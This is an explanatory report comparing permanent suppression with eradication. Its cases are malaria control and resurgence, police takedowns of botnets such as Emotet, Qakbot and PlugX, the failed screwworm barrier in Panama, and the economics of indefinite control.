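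Even perfect control of human infections would not eliminate the malaria parasites that monkeys carry in South-East Asia. Mosquitoes can pass these parasites to people, and the Commission described such infections as common in parts of the region. There is no clear evidence that the parasites keep spreading from person to person. WHO defines eradication as zero infections with *human* malaria parasites, so occasional cases from monkeys would not count against it. If a monkey parasite adapted to spread between people, control measures would have to continue even after the human parasites were eradicated.

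### Where malaria stands now

WHO estimates that there were 282 million malaria cases in 2024, nine million more than in 2023, and 610,000 deaths. It revises its estimates for past years, so these totals are not directly comparable with the older ones for 2015. About 95% of the deaths were in Africa, where three quarters of those who died were children under five, according to Arab News' *WHO warns of increase in malaria cases and deaths*. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda had more than half of all cases.

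The world is far from meeting WHO's malaria targets. The strategy called for the rate of new cases to fall by 75% between 2015 and 2025, from 59 per 1,000 people at risk to about 15. Gulf Times reports that the rate in 2024 was higher than in 2015, which makes it roughly four times the target. In allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026), a WHO official confirmed that Africa was missing its targets for both cases and deaths. The Commission's first deadline, to eliminate malaria outside Africa by 2030, is also in doubt. About 17 million of the cases in 2024 were outside WHO's African region, though some of those were in countries such as Sudan, which is in Africa but belongs to a different WHO region.

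Some countries are doing much better than the totals suggest. Cambodia's cases fell by 84% in 2025, according to Quick News Africa's *Cambodia records 84% drop in malaria cases in 2025* (2026). In Burkina Faso, one of the ten worst-affected countries, cases fell by 32% and deaths by 44% in a single year, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The country still had 7.3 million cases. If cases kept falling by 32% every year, they would drop below 1,000 in 2049, one year before the Commission's deadline. The Democratic Republic of Congo would start with many more cases. Boechat's *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025* (2026) reports more than 26 million infections there that year.

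## Botnets that return after takedown

A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For well over a decade, police and technology companies have seized or disabled the servers behind botnets in operations known as takedowns. Some operators have rebuilt within weeks, and some infections have remained for years after the operators left. No authority has formally given up on eradicating botnets, but police have come to manage them permanently in practice through repeated operations against the same criminal market.

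### How operators command a botnet

The malicious program on an infected device regularly contacts one of the operator's servers, collects instructions and carries them out. The operators of Emotet, one of the largest botnets, mainly used it to install other criminals' malware for a fee. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes several hundred servers with different functions, which made the network harder to take down.

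The malware on an infected computer needs a way to find a working server. The simplest is a fixed address in its code, which defenders can block or seize. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) discovered in November 2008, used a method that was harder to block. Every day, infected computers generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The operators could send new instructions by registering just one of these names, so defenders had to block all 250.

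In other botnets, known as peer-to-peer botnets, infected machines pass instructions to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. One of these, Sality, ran from 2003 until August 2026.

Whatever the botnet's design, a takedown cuts the device's connection to the operator but leaves the program in place, where it keeps trying to reconnect. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) notes that operators regularly find a way to reconnect and then move the machines beyond the defenders' reach. The devices also tend to keep the weakness that let the program in, so other criminals can infect them too.

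### Sinkholes, warnings and remote clean-up

After seizing a domain or server address, defenders often direct its traffic to a sinkhole, a server they control. Infected devices then contact the sinkhole and receive no instructions from the criminals. The sinkhole records each device's internet address, which gives defenders a rough count of the infections and a way to trace them.

An internet provider can match an IP address to a customer, so defenders usually send warnings through providers or national response teams. Providers can also cut off a machine that its owner fails to clean. But two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their computers.

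Whoever controls a botnet's server can clean infected devices remotely, without relying on their owners, by sending a command or small program that deletes the malware. The FBI has done this in the United States under court warrants.

Altering a stranger's computer without permission is normally illegal, even with good intentions, and one country's warrant does not necessarily cover machines in another. A faulty command could disable a computer in a hospital or factory. Deleting the malware can also destroy evidence, and owners may not hear about the operation until it is over. The Record reported that US authorities began deleting the PlugX worm in August 2024 but were allowed to delay public disclosure until January 2025.

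Authorities have responded by doing as little as possible to each machine. Before the PlugX operation, the FBI tested the deletion commands to confirm that they did not affect a computer's normal functions or collect its contents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. In the operations against the Emotet and Qakbot botnets, police acted only on the botnet's own program and left any other malware in place. This protects owners from intrusive searches, but a computer freed from a botnet may still be infected with more harmful malware.

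### Conficker

Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had only just patched. By January 2009, a third of computers still lacked the patch. Microsoft, domain registries and security researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked domains before the worm's operators could use them. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology of this work, describes it as containment.

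The group made small mistakes twice in March 2009, and the operators used them to update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250 and could also receive updates from other infected machines. In April the operators used it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. The defenders still kept the operators from controlling most of the botnet, and the operators eventually abandoned it.

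Conficker kept spreading after its operators were cut off because the worm needed no instructions to spread. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the number of infections at well over six million in April 2010. Infections peaked around the end of that year, after the worm had apparently run out of vulnerable machines. Nearly a million remained when Asghari and colleagues examined almost six years of sinkhole records.

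The decline was steady but slow, with a median rate of 37% a year across 62 countries. If six million infections had fallen at that rate from the end of 2010, about a million would have been left in September 2014, which fits the count. At the same rate, a million infections would take almost thirty years to fall to one.

Several governments had tried to speed up cleanup by setting up national centres that collected data on infected machines, alerted internet providers and helped owners remove the infections. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centres helped. Cleanup rates in countries with and without them differed so little that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than half the time.

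Staff at the German and Dutch centres said they had passed on the Conficker data, but providers may have ignored the warnings because they considered a botnet without an operator harmless. The infected computers were still exposed to other threats. About 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared addresses day by day, which is probably a fairer test because providers reassign them.

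The owners were also hard to reach. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions it infected, so its victims apparently replaced their computers later than other people did. Countries with more unlicensed software had much higher infection peaks, perhaps because users of pirated Windows often turn off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates, including for unlicensed copies, were among the strongest tools available.

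### Emotet and Qakbot

Police removed Emotet from infected computers but did not stop its operators. In January 2021, police took over the botnet's servers and replaced the malware there with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update and lost contact with the operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts the number of infected computers at about 1.6 million between April 2020 and mid-January 2021.

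The police file was also meant to uninstall Emotet after a delay. The delay was to give German police time to seize evidence, according to International Business Times' *Dangerous Malware Disrupted From Operation Months After Uninstalling Delay*. On 25 April, the file triggered Emotet's removal from roughly one million computers, SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported.

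Emotet returned that November. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, another botnet, TrickBot, began installing Emotet on machines it already controlled. TrickBot had survived a takedown in late 2020, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted over 140,000 TrickBot victims after that takedown. Emotet had been one of TrickBot's main distributors, so some of the computers that helped Emotet return may have originally caught TrickBot from Emotet. If so, the police's decision to leave other malware alone made the return easier.

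The new Emotet was smaller. *Emotet Redux* (2022), from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries between November 2021 and early March 2022, most of them added after mid-January. That count covers less than four months, while the 1.6 million figure covers nine and a half, so the two numbers somewhat overstate how much the botnet shrank. Its size was also unstable, dropping to 2,855 machines after 4 March and then rising to 6,435.

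In August 2023, after gaining access to Qakbot's servers, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and told infected computers to download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists over 700,000 infected computers and $8.6 million in seized cryptocurrency. US attorney Martin Estrada said that "we have now taken it out".

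Researchers at Cisco Talos judged, with moderate confidence, that Qakbot's operators were running a separate ransomware campaign that had started just before the takedown and continued after it. On 11 December Microsoft found a new version of Qakbot in emails that posed as messages from the US tax agency and were sent to the hospitality industry. The Hacker News (2023) quoted Selena Larson, an analyst at the security company Proofpoint, as saying that the volume was lower than in past campaigns and that the takedown still seemed to be having an effect.

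The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* alleges that Rustam Gallyamov, of Moscow, and his partners kept installing ransomware after they no longer needed a botnet. They allegedly flooded companies with spam and then tricked employees into giving them access, and these attacks continued until at least January 2025. The charges have not been tested at trial. If they are accurate, the takedown nearly ended the botnet but did not stop the crimes it was used for.

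Emotet and Qakbot differ from the biological cases because their operators can start again even after every infection has been removed. The operators keep copies of the program and can reinstall it as long as they have some way to reach victims. Eradicating a botnet therefore requires arresting or deterring its operators as well as removing their program.

### Lumma and DanaBot

Lumma, which steals passwords, card details and cryptocurrency, recovered faster than either. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes the legal action the company brought against it in May 2025. Microsoft also worked with police to disrupt it. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft raises posse to target dangerous Lumma malware* reports that the company had identified more than 394,000 infected Windows computers over two months. About 1,300 domains were then redirected to Microsoft's sinkholes.

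The defenders failed to seize Lumma's central server, and SC Media reported near-normal activity two months later. The security company Trend Micro found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to usual levels over June and July. Freeing infected computers may achieve less against a program like Lumma, because the criminals already have the passwords it stole.

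Later in 2025, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro reported significant upheaval in the market for such programs, although Lumma kept operating. It is unclear whether exposing the people did more damage than seizing the domains, because the two events came months apart and nobody has measured their effects in the same way.

DanaBot, which began as a program for stealing bank details, took longer to return. Police dismantled it in May 2025, and researchers saw it again six months later. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) reports that its operators had rebuilt its servers on Tor, a network that hides where a server is. Lumma's operators had also moved to hosting companies that concealed them better, including one in Russia.

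These changes resemble the evolution of pesticide resistance, except that operators adapt deliberately and can do so in weeks. Each takedown can therefore make the next one harder. Conficker's operators had earlier adapted in the same way, going from 250 domains a day to 50,000.

### Removing an abandoned worm

The operation against PlugX removed infections that no operator was likely to replace. PlugX is a family of remote-control programs that Chinese state-linked hackers have used for more than 15 years. One version, which copies itself onto USB flash drives, spread around the world after 2020. Its operators had left one of their server addresses unused, and in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7.

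*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes a sinkhole that received about a thousand requests per second from infected machines. Over six months it recorded more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The worm did not properly check who was sending it commands, so, as SecurityWeek reported, anyone who took over the server could have used the infected machines for new attacks. This risk is the best argument against leaving an abandoned botnet alone.

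The researchers worked out two ways to disinfect machines remotely. The simpler one used a single reply from the server to trigger PlugX's built-in self-deletion command. This would clean the computer but not an infected flash drive, which could then infect the computer again. The other method sent a program that could clean both, but only if the drive was plugged in at the time. That program also moved the owner's folders and deleted files that the worm had copied, which the researchers considered very intrusive.

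Security Affairs explained that Sekoia left the decision to national authorities because of the legal risk. The company built a website where officials could see infections in their own country and choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records and 22 showed interest in disinfection, but only ten carried it out. French prosecutors and police supervised the work, which mostly used the simpler method.

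The campaign sent 59,475 clean-up commands to 5,539 addresses, nearly eleven per address, so many machines probably shared an address or were reinfected. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks by January 2025. Even if the two totals do not overlap, they add up to only about a tenth of the addresses that contacted the sinkhole in a day.

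The operation removed PlugX from some computers but was far from complete, and Aimé and Meslay call the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it spreads. Still, a computer cleaned of PlugX is more likely to stay clean than one cleaned of Emotet, because no criminal group is trying to reinstall this version of PlugX. The main danger is reinfection from a stored flash drive that still carries the worm.

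### From single takedowns to repeated disruption

Operation Endgame, which European and North American police began in 2024, is the clearest example of the newer approach. In successive rounds, police have targeted the programs that give ransomware gangs their first access to a network.

| Round | Targets included | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Smokeloader, SystemBC, Pikabot, Bumblebee | Botnets disrupted; help for victims with clean-up |
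| May 2025 | DanaBot | DanaBot dismantled, but active again by November |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 15,000 websites cleaned; 27 million stolen credentials recovered |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 servers and 257 domains seized; 681 websites cleaned |

The details of the 2024 round come from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware and helped with the clean-up. *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) reported the website clean-up in June, and *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the recovery of the credentials.

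Police targeted StealC, a password stealer, twice in five months. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, writes that investigators dismantled 102 of its servers in November, building on the seizures in June. The first round was not enough, either because the operators had replaced what they lost or because the police had missed much of the infrastructure.

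Police have also started cleaning websites that spread malware. Gootloader spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. Its operators manipulated search engines so that these sites ranked highly, according to the Dutch police statement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). Cleaning a website can prevent many new infections, though the operators can hack other sites.

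Between takedowns, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, collects data from sinkholes and sends network owners and national response teams daily reports of infected machines. Some national teams also run their own sinkholes. In November 2026, police also passed stolen credentials to Shadowserver, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have leaked.

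The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, had been helping to find and remove the Sality botnet's infrastructure since 2017. On 31 August 2026, investigators sinkholed the botnet and disabled the operator's command channel. As with Conficker, this isolated the infected machines without cleaning them.

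Police never announced a change of aim like the one for malaria in 1969 or for cane toads in 2010. They still talk about dismantling criminal groups, but the stated aims of particular operations are often more modest. Steven Masada of Microsoft described the Lumma action in terms of suppression, saying it was designed to slow attackers down, make their campaigns less effective and reduce their profits.

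Repeated disruption makes sense when police can't arrest the operators. US prosecutors charged Gallyamov and seized his cryptocurrency, but they did not announce an arrest. If police can't stop a group from rebuilding, they can still force it to spend money on rebuilding more often. Whether this deters anyone depends on how the cost of rebuilding compares with the profits, and the operators know both figures much better than the police do.

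### How to measure success

Defenders usually count internet addresses rather than infected machines. Many German providers gave customers a new address every day, while Dutch customers could keep one for months, so a weekly count made Germany look far worse than it was. Conficker's sinkhole recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, many times the number of infected machines. Counts can also be too low, because many computers can share one address. Asghari and colleagues reduced the problem by counting addresses per hour. This works well for measuring how fast infections decline, but it misses machines that are switched off.

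Sinkholes also miss a botnet that returns on new servers. Lumen counted the new Emotet from traffic on its network, and Trend Micro tracked Lumma through attempted attacks on its customers. Figures from before and after a takedown therefore often come from different methods, and small differences between them mean little.

Operators' income would be a better measure of whether disruption deters them, but only the operators know it. Seizures are a poor substitute. By May 2025 the US government held over $24 million in cryptocurrency seized from Gallyamov, but without knowing what the group earned, nobody can say whether this was most of its profits or a loss it could tolerate. Some of the value may also reflect changes in cryptocurrency prices.

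The time until a botnet returns is easier to observe. Emotet was gone for about ten months, DanaBot for six and Qakbot for less than four, while Lumma began rebuilding within weeks. But Qakbot returned with a single small campaign and Lumma recovered almost fully, so the dates alone make the two returns look more alike than they were. The dates also don't show whether criminals used another group's malware in the meantime.

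Police announcements mostly give the number of servers, domains and stolen credentials. These counts are a useful record of what the police did, but like the number of lionfish caught in a derby, they don't show how much of the population is left or how much harm the operation prevented. The most important figure is the number of people and companies spared an attack, but it is hard to estimate without a comparison group of criminals whom the police left alone.

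Even an apparently complete success can be hard to credit to a takedown. Sality had as many as a million machines at its peak, but TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints* gives a little over 15,000 at the time of the final operation. If both figures are roughly right, the botnet had already shrunk by about 98%. Years of server removals and the gradual replacement of old computers probably both contributed, but no one has separated their effects.

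## What happens when control lapses

A suppressed population starts growing again when control stops. How soon it returns depends mostly on how fast it grows and surprisingly little on how far control had reduced it.

### The arithmetic of regrowth

Suppose that control holds a population at a fraction *f* of its old level and then ends. If the population grows at a continuous rate *r*, it stands at *f* e^(*rt*) of the old level after *t* years. It is back to that level when this equals 1, which takes

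ln(1/*f*) / *r*.

At a growth rate (*r*) of 0.7 a year, a population doubles about once a year. If control stops when the population is at 10% of its old level, it recovers in 3.3 years, and from 1% it takes 6.6 years. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 3.3 years, although the last animals usually cost far more to find than the first. Sri Lanka had 17 malaria cases in 1963, about one for every 165,000 cases in 1946, yet at the growth rate of the next six years, cases would have returned to the 1946 level in only seven years.

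The formula ignores crowding, which slows the last part of the recovery. In the standard logistic model, where growth slows steadily as the habitat fills, the formula gives roughly the time to reach half the old level. The population held at 10% gets there after 3.1 years and reaches nine tenths of its old level after 6.3. Newcomers shorten the recovery, most of all where suppression has gone deepest, because ten arrivals double a population of ten but add only 1% to a population of a thousand.

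### Seventy-five malaria resurgences

The best collection of evidence on lapses is the 2012 review *Malaria resurgence*, by Justin Cohen and colleagues. They searched medical databases and WHO's libraries for reports in English, French or Spanish of malaria returning, then followed up the references. From 927 separate records they kept 208, which described 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. They counted a resurgence only if malaria rose for more than one season in a place where control had previously reduced it.

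Two reviewers then sorted every suggested cause into three groups, and most resurgences had causes in more than one.

| Suggested cause | Resurgences (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 (91%) |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 (59%) |
| Resistance to drugs or insecticides | 24 (32%) |

Lack of money was the most common reason for a programme to weaken. The abstract gives 39 such resurgences and the main text 37, about half of the 75 either way. India, for example, was more than 30% short of DDT in 1965–66 after American supplies ended. Complacency or poor management contributed to 32 resurgences, war or disaster to 17, and deliberate decisions to end control to 17. One of those decisions was in Zanzibar, where spraying had cut the share of people infected from 76% to under 5%. Its president suspended the programme because he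 believed Africans were "malaria-proof", and within six years the share on the main island had risen to 54%.

Most of these explanations rest on thin evidence. The reviewers found a detailed argument or analysis for only 45 of the 273 suggested causes. Of those 45, 27 were weaker programmes and three were resistance, so the ranking is unchanged but based on far fewer cases. The reviewers also did not distinguish large resurgences from small ones, and they warned that an author's job or research interests could influence which cause the author named.

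A bigger problem is that the review covers only places where malaria came back. Many poor countries have had trouble paying for malaria control, and without knowing how often programmes weakened with no resurgence, we can't tell from these 75 cases how dangerous a budget cut is. The review does usefully report that of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, only four appeared among the resurgences.

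Pilot projects in Africa provide stronger evidence that stopping control causes malaria to return, because many ended on a planned date rather than in response to a local crisis. On the border of Kenya and Tanzania, malaria returned to its old level within three years of a pilot's end. At Garki in Nigeria, the share of people infected rose from under 5% back to about 50% in roughly a year.

Elsewhere the return was slower. The doubling times below are averages calculated from the review's figures.

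| Place | Low point | Later level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debre Zeit, Ethiopia | 1.1 cases per 1,000 people (1980) | 65.9 (1989) | 18 months |
| Indonesia | Under 6,000 cases (1963) | 346,000 (1973) | 20 months or less |
| Thailand | 1.7% of blood tests positive (1969) | 8.0% (within six years) | 32 months |

Changes in testing could distort these rates, and control rarely stopped all at once. In Thailand, donors phased out their support because malaria had become uncommon. The reviewers call this an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, in which a programme's success removes the reason to fund it.

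### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the US government terminated 86% of programmes at its aid agency, USAID, according to *African leaders and regional institutions need to take the bull by the horns*. The government later proposed cutting the President's Malaria Initiative by 45%. Other donors made cuts too.

The largest figures for the effect on malaria are projections. In *Estimating the potential malaria morbidity and mortality avertable*, Symons, Lubinda and colleagues (2025) modelled what the PMI would achieve in 2025 at full strength. According to the Malaria Atlas Project's *MAP Study Highlights Impact of Threatened Malaria Funding Cuts* (2025), it would prevent 13.6 million cases and 104,000 deaths in 27 African countries. The cuts would have caused that much harm only if the whole programme had stopped and nobody had replaced any of it. *Evaluating the impact of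 two decades of USAID interventions* cites another estimate, that USAID prevented about 293,000 malaria deaths a year. Most of USAID's malaria work ran through the PMI, so the nearly threefold difference in deaths probably reflects different methods more than different programmes.

The observed effects so far are more mixed. WHO's latest global estimates, in its 2025 report, cover 2024 and so predate the cuts. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), Sands, who heads the Global Fund, wrote that the figures for 2025 would "most likely show even more cases and deaths" and warned of a massive resurgence. Nine months later, in The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World’s Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026), he called the picture "less alarming than we anticipated", though he was writing about HIV and tuberculosis as well as malaria and said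 that the full impact was still unclear.

Southern Africa has some of the worst national figures. In Botswana, cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, and deaths rose from two to 16, according to allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026). Botswana's president called this a reminder that malaria returns quickly when prevention lapses, but that remark does not attribute the rise to the aid cuts. In Zimbabwe, deaths rose from 45 to 143 between early 2024 and mid-2025, which *Malaria Elimination in Suriname, Timor‐Leste and Georgia* attributes partly to delays in external funding. Cases have risen across the region for two years, and allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) names climate change as a threat alongside the cuts.

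Other countries, including Burkina Faso, improved over the same period. Malawi's cases fell from 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). The head of Malawi's malaria programme credited mosquito nets distributed in 2024 and 2025. Nets work for a few years, so part of this success comes from earlier spending, and countries that fail to replace them may not see the effect until 2027 or later.

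A smaller lapse on Bioko, an island of about 270,000 people in Equatorial Guinea, is much better measured. Funding talks dragged on in 2024, and most prevention work stopped until the second half of the year, although clinics kept treating patients. *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* (Galick, Hergott and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinics confirmed 15,121 malaria cases that year, 41% above the average for 2021 to 2023, and that the share of people who tested positive in a household survey rose from 12.9% to 15.9%. Based on the previous trend, the paper estimates that uninterrupted control would have prevented a quarter of the year's cases. Crews resumed spraying houses in late September, and by the end of the year monthly cases were close to the number expected without the lapse.

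A large new hospital that opened on Bioko in 2024 could have raised the number of recorded cases, but cases there also fell once spraying resumed. The evidence for a full recovery is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because survey teams finished in each community before the sprayers arrived and only the clinic counts show the improvement.

Malaria may return even faster where spraying has been the main protection. In Sakassou, Côte d'Ivoire, new cases rose from about 20 to over 45 per 1,000 people within two months after spraying ended, according to *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual spraying*. However, cases had not dropped when spraying began, and they slowly declined after the rise even though spraying had not resumed, so something else probably caused part of the increase.

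### The screwworm barrier

Governments cleared the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living animals, from the United States, Mexico and Central America by releasing sterile males, the method also used against lampreys on the St Marys River. Workers breed the flies in a factory and sterilize them with radiation, and aircraft release them over infested areas. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) dates eradication in the United States to 1966. The campaign then moved south over four decades and cleared Panama in 2006.

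The screwworm campaign stopped at the border between Panama and Colombia because the border is narrow and cheap to patrol compared with South America, where the fly remained common. Aircraft kept dropping sterile flies over eastern Panama every week to stop wild flies from re-establishing themselves to the north.

A barrier of this kind fails if too many wild males are present. Suppose there are *W* wild males and *S* equally attractive sterile ones, and that the population would multiply by λ each generation without control. A share *W*/(*W* + *S*) of matings is fertile, so the population shrinks only while *W* is below *S*/(λ − 1). If λ is 5 and there are 40,000 sterile males in each generation, the limit is 10,000 wild males. Starting from 5,000, the wild males fall to about 2,800 in the next generation and 900 in the one after. Starting from 20,000, they rise to about 33,000 in the next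 generation. Releases that eliminate a small incursion can therefore fail to stop a large one, and a barrier can look secure until shortly before it fails.

Panama had been recording about 25 cases a year, but in 2023 it had more than 6,500, and Costa Rica also had an outbreak. The fly then spread through every country in Central America and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. Gibbs reports that by October 2026, Mexico and Central America had counted more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people.

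People disagree about why the barrier failed. US officials have pointed to new farms in parts of the barrier zone that once had few animals for the fly to infest, and to more cattle moving through the zone. Others blame cattle smuggling or disrupted inspections during the pandemic. The movement of infested cattle is a convincing explanation for the speed of the later spread, since a truck can carry maggots farther in a day than the flies normally travel in weeks. It is less clear what first let the population in eastern Panama pass the breaking point, and several of these causes may have combined.

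The first case of the current US outbreak came on 3 June 2026. By 22 June there were 15 cases in two states, all in domestic animals (Kite 2026, *New World screwworm in Texas*). The total reached 116 on 6 November, up nearly 55% in about a week. On 12 November it was 128, across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Kite 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas*). These totals are cumulative, and by 6 November 60 of the infested animals no longer needed any measures. But more than half of the 116 cases dated from the previous 30 days. In early December, livestock movement was restricted in all three states (Scott 2026, *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas, New Mexico*).

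The screwworm fly took about three years to return to territory that governments had spent forty years clearing. For most of the time in between, the United States had no screwworms and called this eradication, but the work could never stop. It moved to Panama, where crews suppressed the edge of a population that extended across South America. A region cleared next to a surviving population still needs permanent suppression, but along a shorter line. The cleared countries depend on that line as much as a lamprey-free stream depends on the dam that keeps lampreys out.

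### How much warning people get

If surveys can detect a population only once it reaches a fraction *d* of its old level, the time from detection to full return is ln(1/*d*)/*r*. This time does not depend on the depth of suppression, *f*. At an *r* of 0.7 and a detection level of 5%, people have 4.3 years to respond, whether control had held the population at 1% or at 0.01%. Deeper suppression delays the return, but all of the added delay passes before anyone notices the regrowth. Surveys that could detect 0.5% would give people 3.3 more years to respond.

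In practice, delays in acting have mattered as much as delays in noticing.

| Lapse or breach | When the effect appeared | Whether control regained the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria, Sri Lanka, 1963 | Within months, but officials failed to contain it for four years | Only after decades |
| Sea lamprey, 2020–21 | After about two years | Mostly by 2025, except in Lake Superior |
| Emotet takedown, 2021 | After about ten months | The botnet returned, but smaller |
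| Screwworm, Panama, 2023 | Within the year | No, and the fly was still spreading in late 2026 |
| Malaria, Bioko, 2024 | Within months | Yes, by the end of the year |

On Bioko and the Great Lakes, managers knew that control had stopped, so they could plan to resume it before they had measured any harm. The screwworm barrier failed while releases continued, and the first sign of failure was the outbreak. Pesticide resistance would be similar, since crews could keep treating streams on schedule for years while the treatments gradually stopped working.

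Recovery also depends on whether people still have the means of control. Bioko had trained crews, a working system for counting cases and enough insecticide for most of the island. Madagascar brought malaria back under control by returning to DDT. But Mexico had closed its sterile-fly factory in 2012, when the fly seemed safely confined to the south, and when the barrier failed, the only remaining factory was in Panama. A larger wild population requires proportionally larger releases of sterile males, so every month spent building new factories increases the number of flies they will have to produce.

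## What control without an end date costs

Suppression costs money every year, indefinitely. An eradication campaign costs more for a while and then very little if it works, but it might achieve nothing.

### Comparing the two bills

Economists convert future payments into a present value, the sum someone would have to set aside today to cover them. At 3% interest, a fund of $100 pays out $3 a year for ever, so a permanent cost of $3 a year has a present value of $100. In general, a cost of *C* a year for ever has a present value of *C*/*r*, where *r* is now the discount rate, not a growth rate.

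Lamprey control costs about $25 million a year. If it continues forever, the present value of that spending is $833 million at a discount rate of 3% and $357 million at 7%. The total is lower at 7% because costs in the distant future count for much less. Half of the total comes from the first ten years at 7%, and from the first 23 years at 3%.

Suppose that an attempt to eradicate lampreys has a 30% chance of success and that ordinary control resumes if it fails. The attempt is then worth at most 30% of those sums, or $250 million at 3% and $107 million at 7%. Managers would still have to monitor for lampreys after a success. If that cost $2 million a year, success would save $23 million a year, and the attempt would be worth at most $230 million at 3% and $99 million at 7%. An attempt costing $150 million would therefore be worth making at 3%, but at 7% it would need at least a 46% chance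 of success.

The savings would also be delayed, because crews would have to continue ordinary control until they were confident that the lampreys were gone. The table shows the most an eradication attempt could cost, in millions of dollars of present value, and still pay for itself.

| Chance of success | Savings start now, 3% | Savings start now, 7% | Savings start in 20 years, 3% | Savings start in 20 years, 7% |
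|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 33 | 42 | 8 |
| 30% | 230 | 99 | 127 | 25 |
| 60% | 460 | 197 | 255 | 51 |

The odds and the surveillance cost are invented, but they show how easily the answer can change. A $100 million campaign with a 30% chance of quick success would easily be worth the money at a 3% discount rate. It would not be worth it at 7% if success took 20 years, even with a 60% chance.

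These sums include only the control budget. Eradication would also end the damage that the remaining lampreys do. The Great Lakes fishery is valued at $5.1 billion a year, so if those lampreys reduced its value by 1%, the loss would be $51 million a year, twice the cost of control. Adding that loss would more than triple every figure in the table. Anyone comparing eradication with control would need to measure this damage before arguing about the discount rate.

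### When suppression is the better choice

In *Controlling Established Invaders*, Epanchin-Niell and Hastings (2010) reviewed studies of how best to manage an established invader. They favour counting both the cost of control and the damage, and they found that the answer to even a simple question, such as whether to start at the centre of an invasion or at its outlying patches, depends on the case. According to a later review, *Economics of invasive species policy and management* (Epanchin-Niell 2017), eradication is generally most likely to be worthwhile when people find the invader early and it seldom returns. As the invasion grows, the best policy generally shifts to slowing its spread and eventually to leaving it alone. Slowing the spread can be valuable even if it ultimately fails, because it delays the damage and gives researchers time to develop better methods.

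*The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion* (Olson and Roy, 2003) finds in a mathematical model that the case for eradicating an invader is stronger the faster it grows. If removing an animal costs $100 and the population doubles every year, leaving one animal today means removing two next year for $200, or about $190 in today's money at a 5% discount rate. Waiting is therefore more expensive even if the animal does no damage. If the population grew by only 3% a year, waiting would cost about $98 in today's money, so it would be slightly cheaper unless the animal did more than about $2 of damage in the meantime.

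This example assumes that each animal costs the same to remove. Olson and Roy cite evidence that removing the last 1 to 10% of an invasion can cost as much as removing all the rest. If finding the last animal costs $10,000 and finding one while they are common costs $100, it can be cheaper to leave a small population and remove the animals it adds each year. Their model also rules out reinvasion, so it would overstate the benefit of eradicating lionfish, whose larvae arrive from other countries.

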